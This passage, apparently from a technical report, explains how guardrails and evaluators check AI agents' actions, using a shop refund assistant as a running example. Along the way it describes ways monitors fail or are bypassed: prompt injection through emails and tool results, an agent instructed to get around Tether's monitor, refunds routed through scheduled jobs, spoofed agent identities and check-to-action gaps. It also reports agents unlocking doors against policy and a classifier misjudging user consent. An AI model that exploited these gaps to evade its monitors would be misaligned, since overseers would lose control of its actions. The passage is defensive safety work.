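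The call arrives as text, so the evaluator first parses it into typed fields: a tool name, an order number, an amount in cents and an account. It rejects the call if a field is missing or has the wrong type. Computers compare text alphabetically, which puts "1000" before "200", so an evaluator that left the amount as text would treat a $1,000 refund as under the limit. It would still handle the $250 refund correctly, so testing only that example wouldn't reveal the mistake.

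The evaluator then fetches the order record and any approvals, and selects the rules that apply to this kind of output. Rule 1 covers card numbers in replies, so it doesn't apply. The evaluator checks the rest:

| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant may issue refunds | The tool is the refund tool | Passes |
| Rule 2: a refund above $200 needs approval | 25,000 cents is more than 20,000, and there is no approval on record | Waits |
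| Rule 3: the money goes to the account on the order | The two accounts match | Passes |

Finally, the evaluator combines the results. If any check fails, the verdict is deny. If none fails but at least one is waiting, the verdict is hold, as it is here. Deny takes precedence so that the supervisor doesn't have to review refunds that could never go out.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues define the verdict in Agenra, their policy language, as a similar ordered list of cases. The evaluator denies a call if a prohibition applies or no permit matches, and pauses it if a requirement is unmet. It also checks where the arguments came from and what happened earlier, and allows the call only if every check passes. It then deducts the call from a quota before the tool runs, and a failed attempt still counts. They show that every evaluation of a well-formed call finishes with a single verdict.

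Evaluators combine rules differently, so policy authors need to know how theirs does it. In *Tether*, one matching denial overrides any number of permits, so rule order does not matter. Order does matter in Agenra, because each permission has a quota and the evaluator counts each action against the first permission that fits. As a result, widening a permission can block a legitimate action. Suppose the first permission covers one refund on order B and the second covers one refund on order A. The assistant can refund A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either order, a refund on A uses it up and the refund on B fails. The assistant could also refund A twice, once under each permission.

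Agenra includes a checker for the first of these problems. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy edits to test it. The checker certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. It doesn't look for new dangers such as the duplicate refund, which need a separate check.

Missing data can also produce surprises. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, describe a rule evaluator for agents that control physical devices such as door locks. Each condition names a field, one of seven operators and usually a value to compare with. The evaluator admits a request under this rule:

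allow ⇔ (every guard condition holds) ∧ (no deny condition matches)

A guard condition fails if its field is missing, even if the condition is "not equal to". Equality checks don't ignore stray spaces or convert numbers to text, and a sensor reading dated in the future doesn't count as fresh. But a deny condition with a missing field doesn't match. The paper's front-door policy has a deny condition that keeps the door locked when the house is in vacation or lockdown mode. If the mode is missing from the record and the other conditions hold, the door opens. The evaluator therefore fails open on that condition, although the paper states that any missing field leads to a denial. A policy author could prevent this by listing the acceptable modes in a guard condition instead.

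### What a monitor can enforce by stopping things

A monitor that can only watch a program and halt it cannot enforce every rule, however good its code. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) builds on his result.

A safety property says that some bad thing never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo it. If *Bad* is the set of forbidden sequences of actions, then

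*s* ∈ *Bad* ⇒ *sz* ∈ *Bad* for every continuation *z*

The limit exists because a monitor can observe only what has happened so far. If it halts a program after the sequence *s*, it does so regardless of what the program would have done next, so it must treat every continuation of *s* as a violation.

The shop's rule on approvals is a safety property, because an unapproved $250 refund breaks it at the moment of payment. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. However long a customer has waited, the refund may still come, and halting the assistant won't make it come sooner. A five-day deadline would create a definite moment of violation, but the monitor couldn't prevent the violation by halting the assistant, because the deadline would still pass.

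A monitor also can't enforce rules that compare separate runs. To check that a customer's name doesn't affect the refund, it would need information about what the assistant would have offered somebody else. *Tether* acknowledges that its monitor has both limits.

Guardrails can do slightly more than Schneider's monitor, since they can deny one call and let the agent continue, or mask part of a reply. Amer and colleagues note that monitors that can suppress or insert actions enforce a larger class of policies. A guardrail that could issue overdue refunds itself could meet the five-day deadline, but because it would have the authority to pay out money, a fault in it could cost the shop much more.

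### When an exact guard can exist

An evaluator must also be able to determine whether an output is forbidden. In November 2026, Amer and colleagues published a theorem about when that is possible.

They treat a policy as a set *B* of forbidden strings, and a guard as a program that reads a prompt and an output and always returns block or pass. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any string and, in finite time, correctly determine whether it belongs to *B*. The theorem says that if a model can produce any finite string, then

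an exact guard exists ⇔ *B* is decidable

If an algorithm can decide whether a string is forbidden, the guard can run that algorithm and block any forbidden string.

For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether some string *w* is forbidden. We try every combination of prompt and random seed until the model produces *w*. The search could take extremely long, but it must end because the model can produce any string. We then give the guard *w* and the prompt that produced it. Because the guard is exact, its verdict on *w* is correct. This procedure decides *B*, so an undecidable policy can't have an exact guard.

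Every guard for an undecidable policy therefore also makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, we could list them as exceptions and obtain an algorithm that decides *B*. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore block infinitely many permitted strings too. The theorem covers guards that are language models. A guard that makes random choices always gets at least one output wrong at least half the time.

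The following examples include some of the paper's cases and some from the shop.

| Policy | Can a guardrail check it exactly? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No reply contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A simple program can scan the text once |
| No reply contains 16 digits in a row | Yes | The same kind of scan works |
| No refund above $200 without approval | Yes | The guardrail compares a number and looks up a record |
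| No false statement of arithmetic | No | No algorithm can identify every true statement of arithmetic |
| No script that would issue a refund if run | No | No algorithm can predict what every script will do |

In the last case, a script could start with a long calculation and issue a refund only if that calculation ends. To predict whether the script will issue the refund, a guard has to determine whether the calculation will end, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

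A guardrail that can monitor the script as it runs doesn't need to make that prediction. It can check the refund call when the script makes it, provided that every such call passes through the guardrail. Amer and colleagues prove that this kind of monitoring is exact when the forbidden actions are on a fixed list and the monitor can see and stop each one. The shop should therefore control access to the payment service instead of reading scripts to spot dangerous ones. Monitoring doesn't help when the harm lies in a message itself, because the monitor still has to evaluate the text before it goes out.

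A guardrail can check exactly for 16 digits in a row, but it would pass a reply that spells out a card number in words.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no error rate for any real guardrail, because it is only about how many strings a guard misjudges, and those infinitely many strings could all be ones that the model almost never produces. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs as rarely as we like. The guard passes the permitted outputs on a finite list that covers nearly all use, and blocks everything else. When the policy is undecidable, however, no general method can build such a guard from every such list.

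Real models also have length limits, so they can't produce every string. The number of possible outputs is finite, and in principle an exact guard could look each one up in a table. For replies of ordinary length, that table would be far too large to build. The theorem doesn't establish whether a compact equivalent of the table exists for a particular system.

As with auto mode's tests, an average error rate doesn't limit the losses from attackers. Suppose a fraction *α* of uses come from attackers, each of these uses gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability *σ*, and each success causes a loss of at least *λ*. The expected loss per use is then at least *ασλ*. If one ticket in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs the shop $900, the expected loss is at least 45 cents per ticket. This calculation also applies to decidable policies.

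A vendor who promises a perfect guardrail for any policy is therefore promising the impossible. A claim that a product misses 1% of forbidden replies in ordinary use could be true, but only measurement can settle it. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that several of their results are close to known ones, including a 2006 theorem about checking programs before they run.

### Reducing trust in the code

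Even when an exact evaluator is possible, the shop needs to know whether the one it installed works. Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can determine, for every possible guard, whether it is sound. Developers can still prove facts about a particular evaluator.

Agenra and Tether both do this in Lean, the programming language that Sankar and colleagues also used to check their proofs. A proof about a simplified model of an evaluator could miss a mistake in the program that runs. Agenra reduces this risk by compiling the functions its proofs are about into the core that checks live calls. Tether uses one definition as both the formal specification and the running monitor.

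Tether's general proofs cover how the evaluator combines rules and updates its records. For instance, adding a permissive rule can't cancel an existing denial, and a denied action leaves the security records unchanged. Tether also proves seven facts about the policy used in its tests. One is that no sequence of allowed actions can bring data labelled secret into the agent's context if it wasn't there at the start. A language model helped write these proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step.

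All these proofs start from a description of what the agent is doing. A refund call provides that description in its fields, but a terminal command may not. For example, an agent might upload a harmless report, copy a confidential file over it, and then run the same upload command again. Only the first upload should be allowed.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds its network requests, and records its system calls. It translates this record into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload". When the agent copies the confidential file, the label "sensitive" moves with the data, so the monitor blocks the second upload. If the command passes, Tether applies its changes to the real system. Otherwise, it discards them.

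The translation step has not been proven correct. If it misses a copy, the monitor will apply its logic correctly, but to a false record. Tether's designers looked for such gaps with randomly generated workflows and with an agent told to get around the monitor. As they fixed the gaps they found, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions, but the agent was tested on only ten tasks, so gaps may remain.

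On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). These figures include only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. Of the other runs that its designers could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other could not be judged without understanding the content. For example, an agent might insert malicious code into a file it has permission to edit, and no rule about the movement of data would catch that.

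Agenra's proofs didn't give it a better score than ordinary code in live trials. Planted instructions led one unguarded model to send out a private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced that to zero, but so did a simpler guard the researchers wrote by hand. Proofs are more valuable for cases that nobody has tested. They also add little run time. Agenra took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds on typical workflows of three to five calls, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 milliseconds for a Python version.

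Both designs still rely on parts that the proofs don't cover.

| Part still trusted | What its failure could do at the shop |
|---|---|
| Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime | Accept a false proof, or turn correct code into a faulty program |
| Policy translator | Lose the approval rule while converting the policy |
| Adapters that carry calls between the agent, the evaluator and the tools | Show the evaluator a refund of $25 and send the payment service one of $250 |
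| Source labels | Mark a customer's ticket as a trusted shop record |
| Tools and records | Pay twice for one call, or supply the wrong account for an order |

Tether also depends on the operating system, its tracing software and its network proxy. The adapters deserve particular attention because each organization uses different tools and so needs new adapter code that nobody else has tested. The proofs don't cover outputs that never reach the evaluator.

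### 378,000 states

Testing can also justify trust in a small evaluator. Zhan and colleagues' evaluator and their tool for checking policy updates total about 160 lines of Python, which is much closer to Anderson's requirement of smallness than most guardrails are.

Their front-door policy has seven conditions. Four concern the permission to unlock the door, two concern evidence that the resident is there, and one is the deny condition on the house's mode. For each condition, Zhan and colleagues chose one to three values that satisfy it and two to six that violate it. The violations included missing fields, numbers in place of text, near-identical spellings and a sensor reading exactly at the 30-second limit.

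Combining all these values gave 378,000 states, which covered every combination of violated conditions. The evaluator admitted only the 54 states that satisfied the whole policy, and it correctly listed the violated conditions in each of the others. Admitting the 54 matters as much as rejecting the rest, because an evaluator that denied everything would also have admitted no forbidden requests.

Zhan and colleagues then checked whether their tests could detect mistakes. They built eight faulty evaluators, including one that accepted readings dated in the future and one that ignored deny conditions, and each failed at least one test. In a further 200,000 random states, the real evaluator always gave the same result as a second program written separately for the same policy.

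This is strong evidence for the one policy, but weaker than a proof. A text field can hold an unlimited number of values, and the grid included only a few for each condition. The tests could have missed a mistake that appears only with an unusual character, for example.

### Correct verdicts under the wrong policy

A proof or an exhaustive test shows that

the evaluator allows *a* ⇔ the written policy permits *a*

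Neither shows that the policy is what the shop wants, as with the $900 store credit. Zhan and colleagues demonstrated the difference by cutting the front-door policy down to its four conditions on permission. The evaluator then admitted all 24 requests in which the evidence of the resident's presence was out of date or came from an unacceptable source. Its code was unchanged, and every verdict was correct under the shorter policy.

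The full policy can also open the door for the wrong person. It accepts a recent signal from the resident's phone as evidence that the resident is there, so a thief standing near the door with the stolen phone meets that condition.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues found a similar gap in one of their own policies. The agent's task was to send Alice the public parts of a private report. The policy required the message to be public, to go to Alice and to be sent only once, but it did not require the text to come from the report. No attack in the live trials exploited the gap, but when the researchers replayed the recorded calls, the policy admitted five that their hand-written guard rejected.

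An added rule required the message to come from the tool that extracts the report's public parts. This rule blocked all five calls and still allowed the six legitimate ways of doing the task. But an agent could still feed an attacker's text into that tool and send Alice the result, so the policy also needed a rule about the tool's input. The evaluator applied each version of the policy correctly, but people had to notice which rules were missing.

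Tether lets a policy author state a broader requirement separately and then try to prove that the detailed rules satisfy it. If the shop required approval for every payout above $200, the proof would fail on the store credit and reveal the missing rule. But like ActGov's solver, this check covers only the stated requirements. A requirement limited to refunds would still let the store credit through.

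## Evaluators that are language models

Suppose the shop adds a rule that no reply may promise an unapproved payment. Ordinary code can't apply this rule reliably. "Don't worry, we'll make this right" might be such a promise, while "I'm afraid we can't offer you $240" is not, even though it names the sum.

Users' requests cause the same difficulty. Whether "clean up old branches" covers branches on a shared server depends on what the user meant. A language model can at least attempt judgements like these, so designers often use one as the evaluator when a policy depends on meaning or intent.

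### Two claims about a trusted evaluator

Anyone who lists a language-model evaluator as trusted in a threat model assumes that nobody has tampered with its code, instructions or model. They also assume that it judges correctly, even when it reads text written to mislead it.

A rule evaluator gives the right verdict if its code is correct and nobody changes it. For example, code that compares 25,000 cents with 20,000 gives the same answer whatever the customer's ticket says. A language model, however, receives the policy and the output as text in a single input. An attacker who controls the output can therefore influence the verdict without tampering with anything.

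*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a guardrail that runs the agent and the evaluator in separate processes. The agent cannot read or change the evaluator's code or policy files. In tests under the default settings, three of 280 attacks still got through. In all three, the evaluator's language model judged an ambiguous action to be harmless, although nobody had tampered with the evaluator.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

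According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to it.

The classifier is a language model, originally Sonnet 4.6. Its prompt contains more than 20 default rules on what to block, a few exceptions, and a description of which repositories and services count as the user's own. It also includes instructions to check the block rules first, then the exceptions, then whether the user authorised the action.

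The model evaluates an action in up to two stages. In the first, it is told to answer yes or no immediately and to err towards blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same prompt with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Reasoning is slow and expensive, so auto mode reserves it for the minority of actions flagged in the first stage.

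Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose, which the agent could use to argue for approval. Anthropic also removes tool results, because hostile instructions usually arrive in them.

This protection leaves the classifier with less information about where things came from. Suppose the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", which the user never named. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

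Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. With only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested, so Anthropic kept the user's messages in the input as evidence of consent.

Some hostile text can still reach the classifier inside a tool call, for example in the body of an email. If the shop copied this design, its evaluator would also read every ticket, because the assistant's user is a customer.

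The agent still reads tool results, so auto mode has a separate scanner for them. If a result appears to contain planted instructions, the scanner adds a warning before the agent reads it. To succeed, an attack has to get past the scanner, redirect the agent, and get it to issue a command that the classifier accepts as safe and in line with the user's request.

### Error rates on three datasets

The second stage can release an action that the first stage flagged, but it can't catch one that the first stage let through. For a dangerous action,

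*P*(miss) = *P*(stage 1 allows) + *P*(stage 1 flags) × *P*(stage 2 allows | stage 1 flagged)

Adding the second stage can therefore only increase the miss rate. Its purpose is to reduce false alarms, and Anthropic's figures show both effects.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
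| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These rates imply that the second stage releases about 95% of the harmless actions and about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage flags.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval of a similar action as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

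To see what the rates might mean in use, suppose agents attempt 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous:

- Missed: 17% of 20 is 3.4, so about 3 dangerous actions run.
- Wrongly blocked: 0.4% of 9,980 is about 40 harmless actions.

Auto mode would block about 57 actions, and about 40 of those blocks (70%) would be mistakes, even though it blocks only one harmless action in 250. With the first stage alone, it would let about one dangerous action run but would block almost 850 harmless ones. The agent can usually recover from a wrong block by finding another route, so 40 wrong blocks are tolerable, but users would probably turn off a guardrail that produced 850.

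The number 20 is an assumption. The false alarm rate comes from ordinary work at Anthropic, but the miss rate comes from 52 selected actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. If all 20 resembled the synthetic attempts to leak data, only about one would get through.

### Comparison with human reviewers

A 17% miss rate would be poor compared with a careful reviewer's, but many users don't review carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. It also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

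The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers became less careful as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers refused six that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the total stopped only slightly, to 943 (89.6%).

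Anthropic produced these figures about a product it sells. The experiment also favoured auto mode in some ways. The testers were not risking their own projects, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas most of the misses Anthropic had examined earlier involved unclear consent. The results support using auto mode instead of approving commands out of habit, but they offer little evidence about how it compares with an engineer who reads each command before changing a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review such high-stakes changes themselves.

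In a second comparison, a model graded the harm in real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also found weaknesses by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and the miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

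Anthropic made this improvement mainly by giving the classifier more context. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, and a check on whether an upload's destination is public or private. These facts come from the system rather than from the agent's account of it, so the classifier regains some of the missing information without seeing the agent's arguments.

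Anthropic has also changed the classifier so that it is supposed to refuse any attempt to send code or secrets outside, even if the user asked for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted instructions succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it appears, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, which left the classifier almost nothing to prevent.

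### Model checkers and exact conditions

Language models are a poor substitute for code when a policy consists of exact conditions. Zhan and colleagues' rule evaluator for a front door passed 378,000 tests. They also asked four open-weight language models to enforce the same policy. Two of the models were tested with reasoning both on and off, which gave six configurations. Each configuration received 120 requests that the policy forbade and 60 that it permitted.

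| Who decides | Forbidden requests accepted | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with no rule | 87% | 1% |
| Agent with a one-line rule | 91% | 4% |
| Agent with the full policy in prose | 25% | 17% |
| Separate language-model checker | 18% | 9% |
| Rule evaluator | 0% | 0% |

The one-line rule told the agent to confirm that the resident was home before unlocking the door, but nothing forced it to check. With the full policy, the agent usually did check. In 177 of 183 wrongful unlocks, it had retrieved data showing that it should not unlock the door.

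The models tended to accept values that were nearly right. When given the full policy, they accepted 69% of requests in which a value differed from the correct one only in capitalization and 33% of those in which a sensor reading was one or two seconds too old, compared with 14% of those in which the value was plainly different. Ignoring small differences helps a model understand a customer's misspellings, but it is dangerous when the model has to compare account numbers.

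An unsupported claim of permission could also lead a model to skip checking the state of the house. When one model with no rule received an instruction alone, it almost always read the state and then left the door locked. When the message also claimed permission, the model read the state in only 10 of 60 cases and unlocked the door in 53.

The averages hide large differences between models. The best separate checker accepted 2.5% of forbidden requests and refused no permitted ones, while the worst accepted 47.5%. Another refused 40% of permitted requests. Verdicts also varied between runs when sampling involved some randomness, as it often does in ordinary use. For two of the models with the full policy, 26 of 60 forbidden states were accepted in some runs and refused in others.

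All the models were small enough to run locally in compressed form, so a larger model might do better. The task also favoured code, because every condition was a comparison with stored data. The results provide no evidence about rules such as "no reply promises an unapproved payment", for which nobody has an equivalent rule evaluator.

The same models did much better at translating the prose policy into a form the rule evaluator could apply. Across five policies, 28 of their 30 translations passed an automatic check on the first attempt, and the other two passed after one correction. The model that accepted 88% of forbidden requests when given the full prose policy translated all five policies correctly. A shop could therefore draft its exact rules with a language model, review them once, and use code to make each decision.

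### Long policies

Checking compliance with policies about meaning still requires a language model, and these policies can contain dozens of rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply such policies to 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model had to list every rule the conversation broke.

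The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next had about 29, including exceptions and extra conditions. The hardest had about 33 and used invented terms that each policy defined, so that a model couldn't rely on familiar ideas of safety. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, listed exactly the right rules in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases, from easiest to hardest. These figures exclude cases where the model refused to answer.

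They aren't miss rates, because an evaluator can return the correct verdict despite listing one rule too many. Exact matching is also harder with longer policies. If a model judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get every rule right in

0.96¹⁶ ≈ 52% of cases with 16 rules, and 0.96²⁹ ≈ 31% with 29 rules

These are close to the measured results, so much of the first drop may come from the number of rules rather than the exceptions. The same accuracy would give 26% with 33 rules, about twice the measured figure, so the invented terms seem to have made the task harder.

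Models often reacted to a keyword without checking how the conversation used it. GPT-5.5 could treat a statement the chatbot quoted or denied as if the chatbot had endorsed it. Under the shop's new rule, the same mistake would block "we can't offer you $240" because the reply mentions a payment. Models also applied exceptions too readily when a single phrase seemed to fit.

Smaller models built for this work did better when they checked rules one at a time. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open-weight model that takes its policy as input, found the exact set in 2.0% of the second group when it read the whole policy, and in 42.3% when it judged each rule separately. The researchers had already gathered the exceptions relevant to each rule, which a working guardrail would have to do for itself. Judging rules separately helped little on policies with invented terms, where the model reached only 8.0%.

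Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Other language models wrote both the policies and the labels, and experts checked only a sample, agreeing with more than 90% of the labels in it.

### Rules that drop out of the context

A model can't apply a rule it doesn't receive. Agents often accumulate more text than fits in the model's context, the text it can process at once, so software cuts or summarises the older parts. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied what happens to a policy when this software treats the policy like any other message.

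The study replayed the histories of customer-service and coding agents with artificially tight context limits. The policy always survived in a protected part of the context, but what happened to it among the ordinary messages depended on the software. One method lost the policy in 85% of cases by the time other material filled half the available space. Two others kept it until the space was full, then one dropped it and the other weakened it in a summary. In the shop, "a refund above $200 needs human approval" might become "take care with large refunds", which permits far more.

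The study concerns the agent's context, but a language-model evaluator that receives its policy as text has the same weakness if the policy and the conversation share limited space. Auto mode keeps its standard rules in a fixed template, but the user's limits are in the conversation, so software that shortens the transcript could remove a limit such as "don't touch the live site".

The evidence shows that rules can disappear, but not that this happens often or leads to harm. None of the original histories came close to filling the available space. In a separate test of 90 runs, the policy was missing or damaged in 20, but no model proposed a forbidden action in any run. Hints in the tool descriptions about what was allowed may have helped the models avoid forbidden actions.

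Santos-Grueiro recommends checking before each call whether the complete set of relevant rules fits in the available space, and stopping if it doesn't. In 48 tests with too little space for some policies, a system that only repeated the relevant rules went ahead with an incomplete set 25 times. With the check, it stopped in all 25 cases. A more elaborate design showed no measured advantage over repeating the rules with this check.

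### Separating the policy from the evidence

Hostile text can compete with the policy even when the whole policy is in the context. Auto mode removes much of that text, but some decisions depend on facts that only an outsider's message contains. *TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much such a message can influence the verdict.

The small model chooses from a fixed list of options. In one example, the policy allows service-fee refunds of up to $5 and refers larger ones to a person. A customer's email asks for $200 and tells the model to skip the checks and approve it. The model has to read the amount from the email but should ignore the instruction.

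It first gives each option *k* a policy score *a*ₖ, using only the policy and the list of options. The network's internal connections prevent the email from affecting this score. The model then reads the email and calculates a correction *r*ₖ, which gives the final score:

*z*ₖ = *a*ₖ + *r*ₖ, where |*r*ₖ| ≤ *β*

The limit *β* also depends only on the policy and the options, so an email cannot raise the limit on its own influence. Suppose the policy scores are 6 for review and 1 for approval, and *β* is 2. An email can at most lower review to 4 and raise approval to 3, so review still wins. In general, no email can change the result if the leading option is ahead by more than 2*β*.

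This guarantee helps only when the policy determines the answer without the evidence, as with "send every refund to review this week". The $5 limit depends on the amount in the email, so the model has to let the email affect the result. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the guarantee applied to every input that the policy alone could settle and to none that needed outside facts. When outside facts are needed, the model relies on its training. It was trained on pairs of similar messages to keep its answer when an instruction is added and change it when a relevant fact changes.

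On three datasets, TrustJev's combined score for accuracy with and without attacks was only 0.57 to 1.05 percentage points higher than that of the best of 14 other methods. Its advantage was larger under repeated attack, where it answered correctly under all 32 attacks in 95.77% of cases, compared with 80.98% for the strongest competitor. The attacks came from a fixed collection and didn't adapt to the model's answers. The tests covered only one size of model and two or three options at a time.

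Separation also can't establish whether the evidence is true. If the $5 policy covered goods that arrived damaged, a customer could lie about the damage without giving the model any instruction.

### Giving the evaluator less to read

Parallax gives its language model less input than auto mode does. The model receives only the action's type and content, not the conversation, user profile or task description. Its instructions are to treat everything in the action as data. It must also repeat a secret string in its answer, and the guardrail blocks the action if the string is missing. A missing string can reveal that hostile text has disrupted the answer, but a misled model could still repeat the string correctly.

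Fokou tested the guardrail by submitting harmful tool calls directly, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The default settings blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate actions. Stricter settings blocked every attack, but also 18 of the legitimate actions (36%). Most of those mistakes came from a smaller classifier, trained to recognise malicious prompts, that wrongly flagged ordinary emails and files.

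The 98.9% reflects more than the language model, which decided only about a quarter of the attack cases. Written rules and the smaller classifier decided nearly all the rest. Fokou also added rules after early tests exposed gaps, so the guardrail might do worse on new attacks. The test included only 50 legitimate actions, so even zero false alarms is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

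The three misses were the deletion of a temporary file, a web request to a plausible address, and a command that displays system settings. Each could be routine or harmful depending on the task, and the evaluator could not tell which because that context was withheld. A shop evaluator with so little information could not tell whether "your $240 is on its way" was true. It would also need the refund record, but not the customer's ticket or the assistant's account of what happened.

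The source of such facts matters even if ordinary code makes the final decision. Xu and colleagues also tested TrustJev on attacks they had inserted into real security alerts from a group of companies. TrustJev classified 97.65% correctly. A system that extracted facts from the alert text and then applied fixed rules got 61.63% right, partly because planted text could corrupt the facts before the rules used them.

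## Checking every output and proving that the check ran

A correct verdict protects the shop only if it determines what the payment service and the customer receive. That depends on conditions that OBPE's proof assumes: every call passes through the guardrail, the evaluator sees every relevant field, and the agent can't falsify its identity. The action that runs must also be the one the evaluator checked.

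### Missed paths, missing fields and false names

The assistant can bypass the refund tool with scheduled jobs as well as scripts. Suppose it schedules a job that issues refunds at midnight. The guardrail checks the request to schedule the job, which looks harmless, but nothing checks the refunds the job issues hours later.

Even designers who look for such routes can miss some. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its core. Son first claimed that these checks covered all 123 paths from an agent to the system. After rebuilding the test, Son counted 59 paths and found that six reached system resources without any check. Son also argues against running the check inside the agent's process, as many guardrail libraries do. Code in that process has the same privileges as the check, so it can skip the check or overwrite the verdict.

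The evaluator also depends on a complete translation of each call into typed fields. Suppose the payment service accepts an optional goodwill payment on top of a refund, but the translation leaves that field out. The assistant proposes a $150 refund with a $600 goodwill payment. The evaluator receives only the $150 refund and allows the call, and the payment service pays $750. A parser that rejects any field it doesn't recognise would prevent this.

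Responses are harder to translate, because few tools declare what they return. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which only 234 described the structure of their output. To remove card numbers from a tool's response, a guardrail needs a description of which fields may contain them.

The agent's identity matters when agents have different limits. Suppose the support assistant can refund up to $50 without approval and the warehouse assistant up to $200. If the calling agent reports its own identity, the support assistant can claim to be the warehouse assistant and refund $120 without approval. OBPE prevents this by taking the identity from the platform. When one agent passes work to another, the platform must identify the agent that makes the final call, or the guardrail may apply the wrong limit.

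### Changes between the check and the effect

A verdict can go out of date before the action runs if a supervisor withdraws an approval or if the data that the call refers to changes. Suppose the assistant proposes a $150 refund to "the account on the order", and the evaluator confirms that this is the card the customer used. A minute later, someone who has stolen the customer's password changes the account on the order. The payment service then looks up the account and pays the thief, although the text of the call never changed. The shop could prevent this by putting the actual account number in the call it releases.

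*Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this problem in language-model agents and proposes three remedies:

- Rewriting the user's request so that the agent is less likely to plan a vulnerable sequence of steps.
- Stopping the agent when its calls match a sequence that a language model flagged in advance as risky.
- Merging the check and the action into one tool, which removes the gap between them.

According to Rashidi, the combination reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% in a benchmark of 66 tasks. Since two thirds of the flaws remained, the shop would do better to close the gap in the payment service than to rely on the agent's planning.

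A web page can also change after an agent has chosen a button but before it clicks, so the click does something else. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines this problem. If the assistant worked through the payment company's website, the evaluator might approve a refund on one order, but the click might refund another.

A hold has to last until the supervisor decides. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five can ask for approval before an action runs, but in all five, another action from the same step could take effect during the wait. For example, the assistant might propose a $240 refund and an email telling the customer the money is on its way. The email would go out even if the supervisor then rejected the refund.

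With real models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which the model proposed such a combination. It didn't happen in ordinary customer-service tasks, where the models made changes one at a time. Khan's remedy is to make every effect pass through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked every failure in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't stop effects that bypass it.

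### Streamed replies

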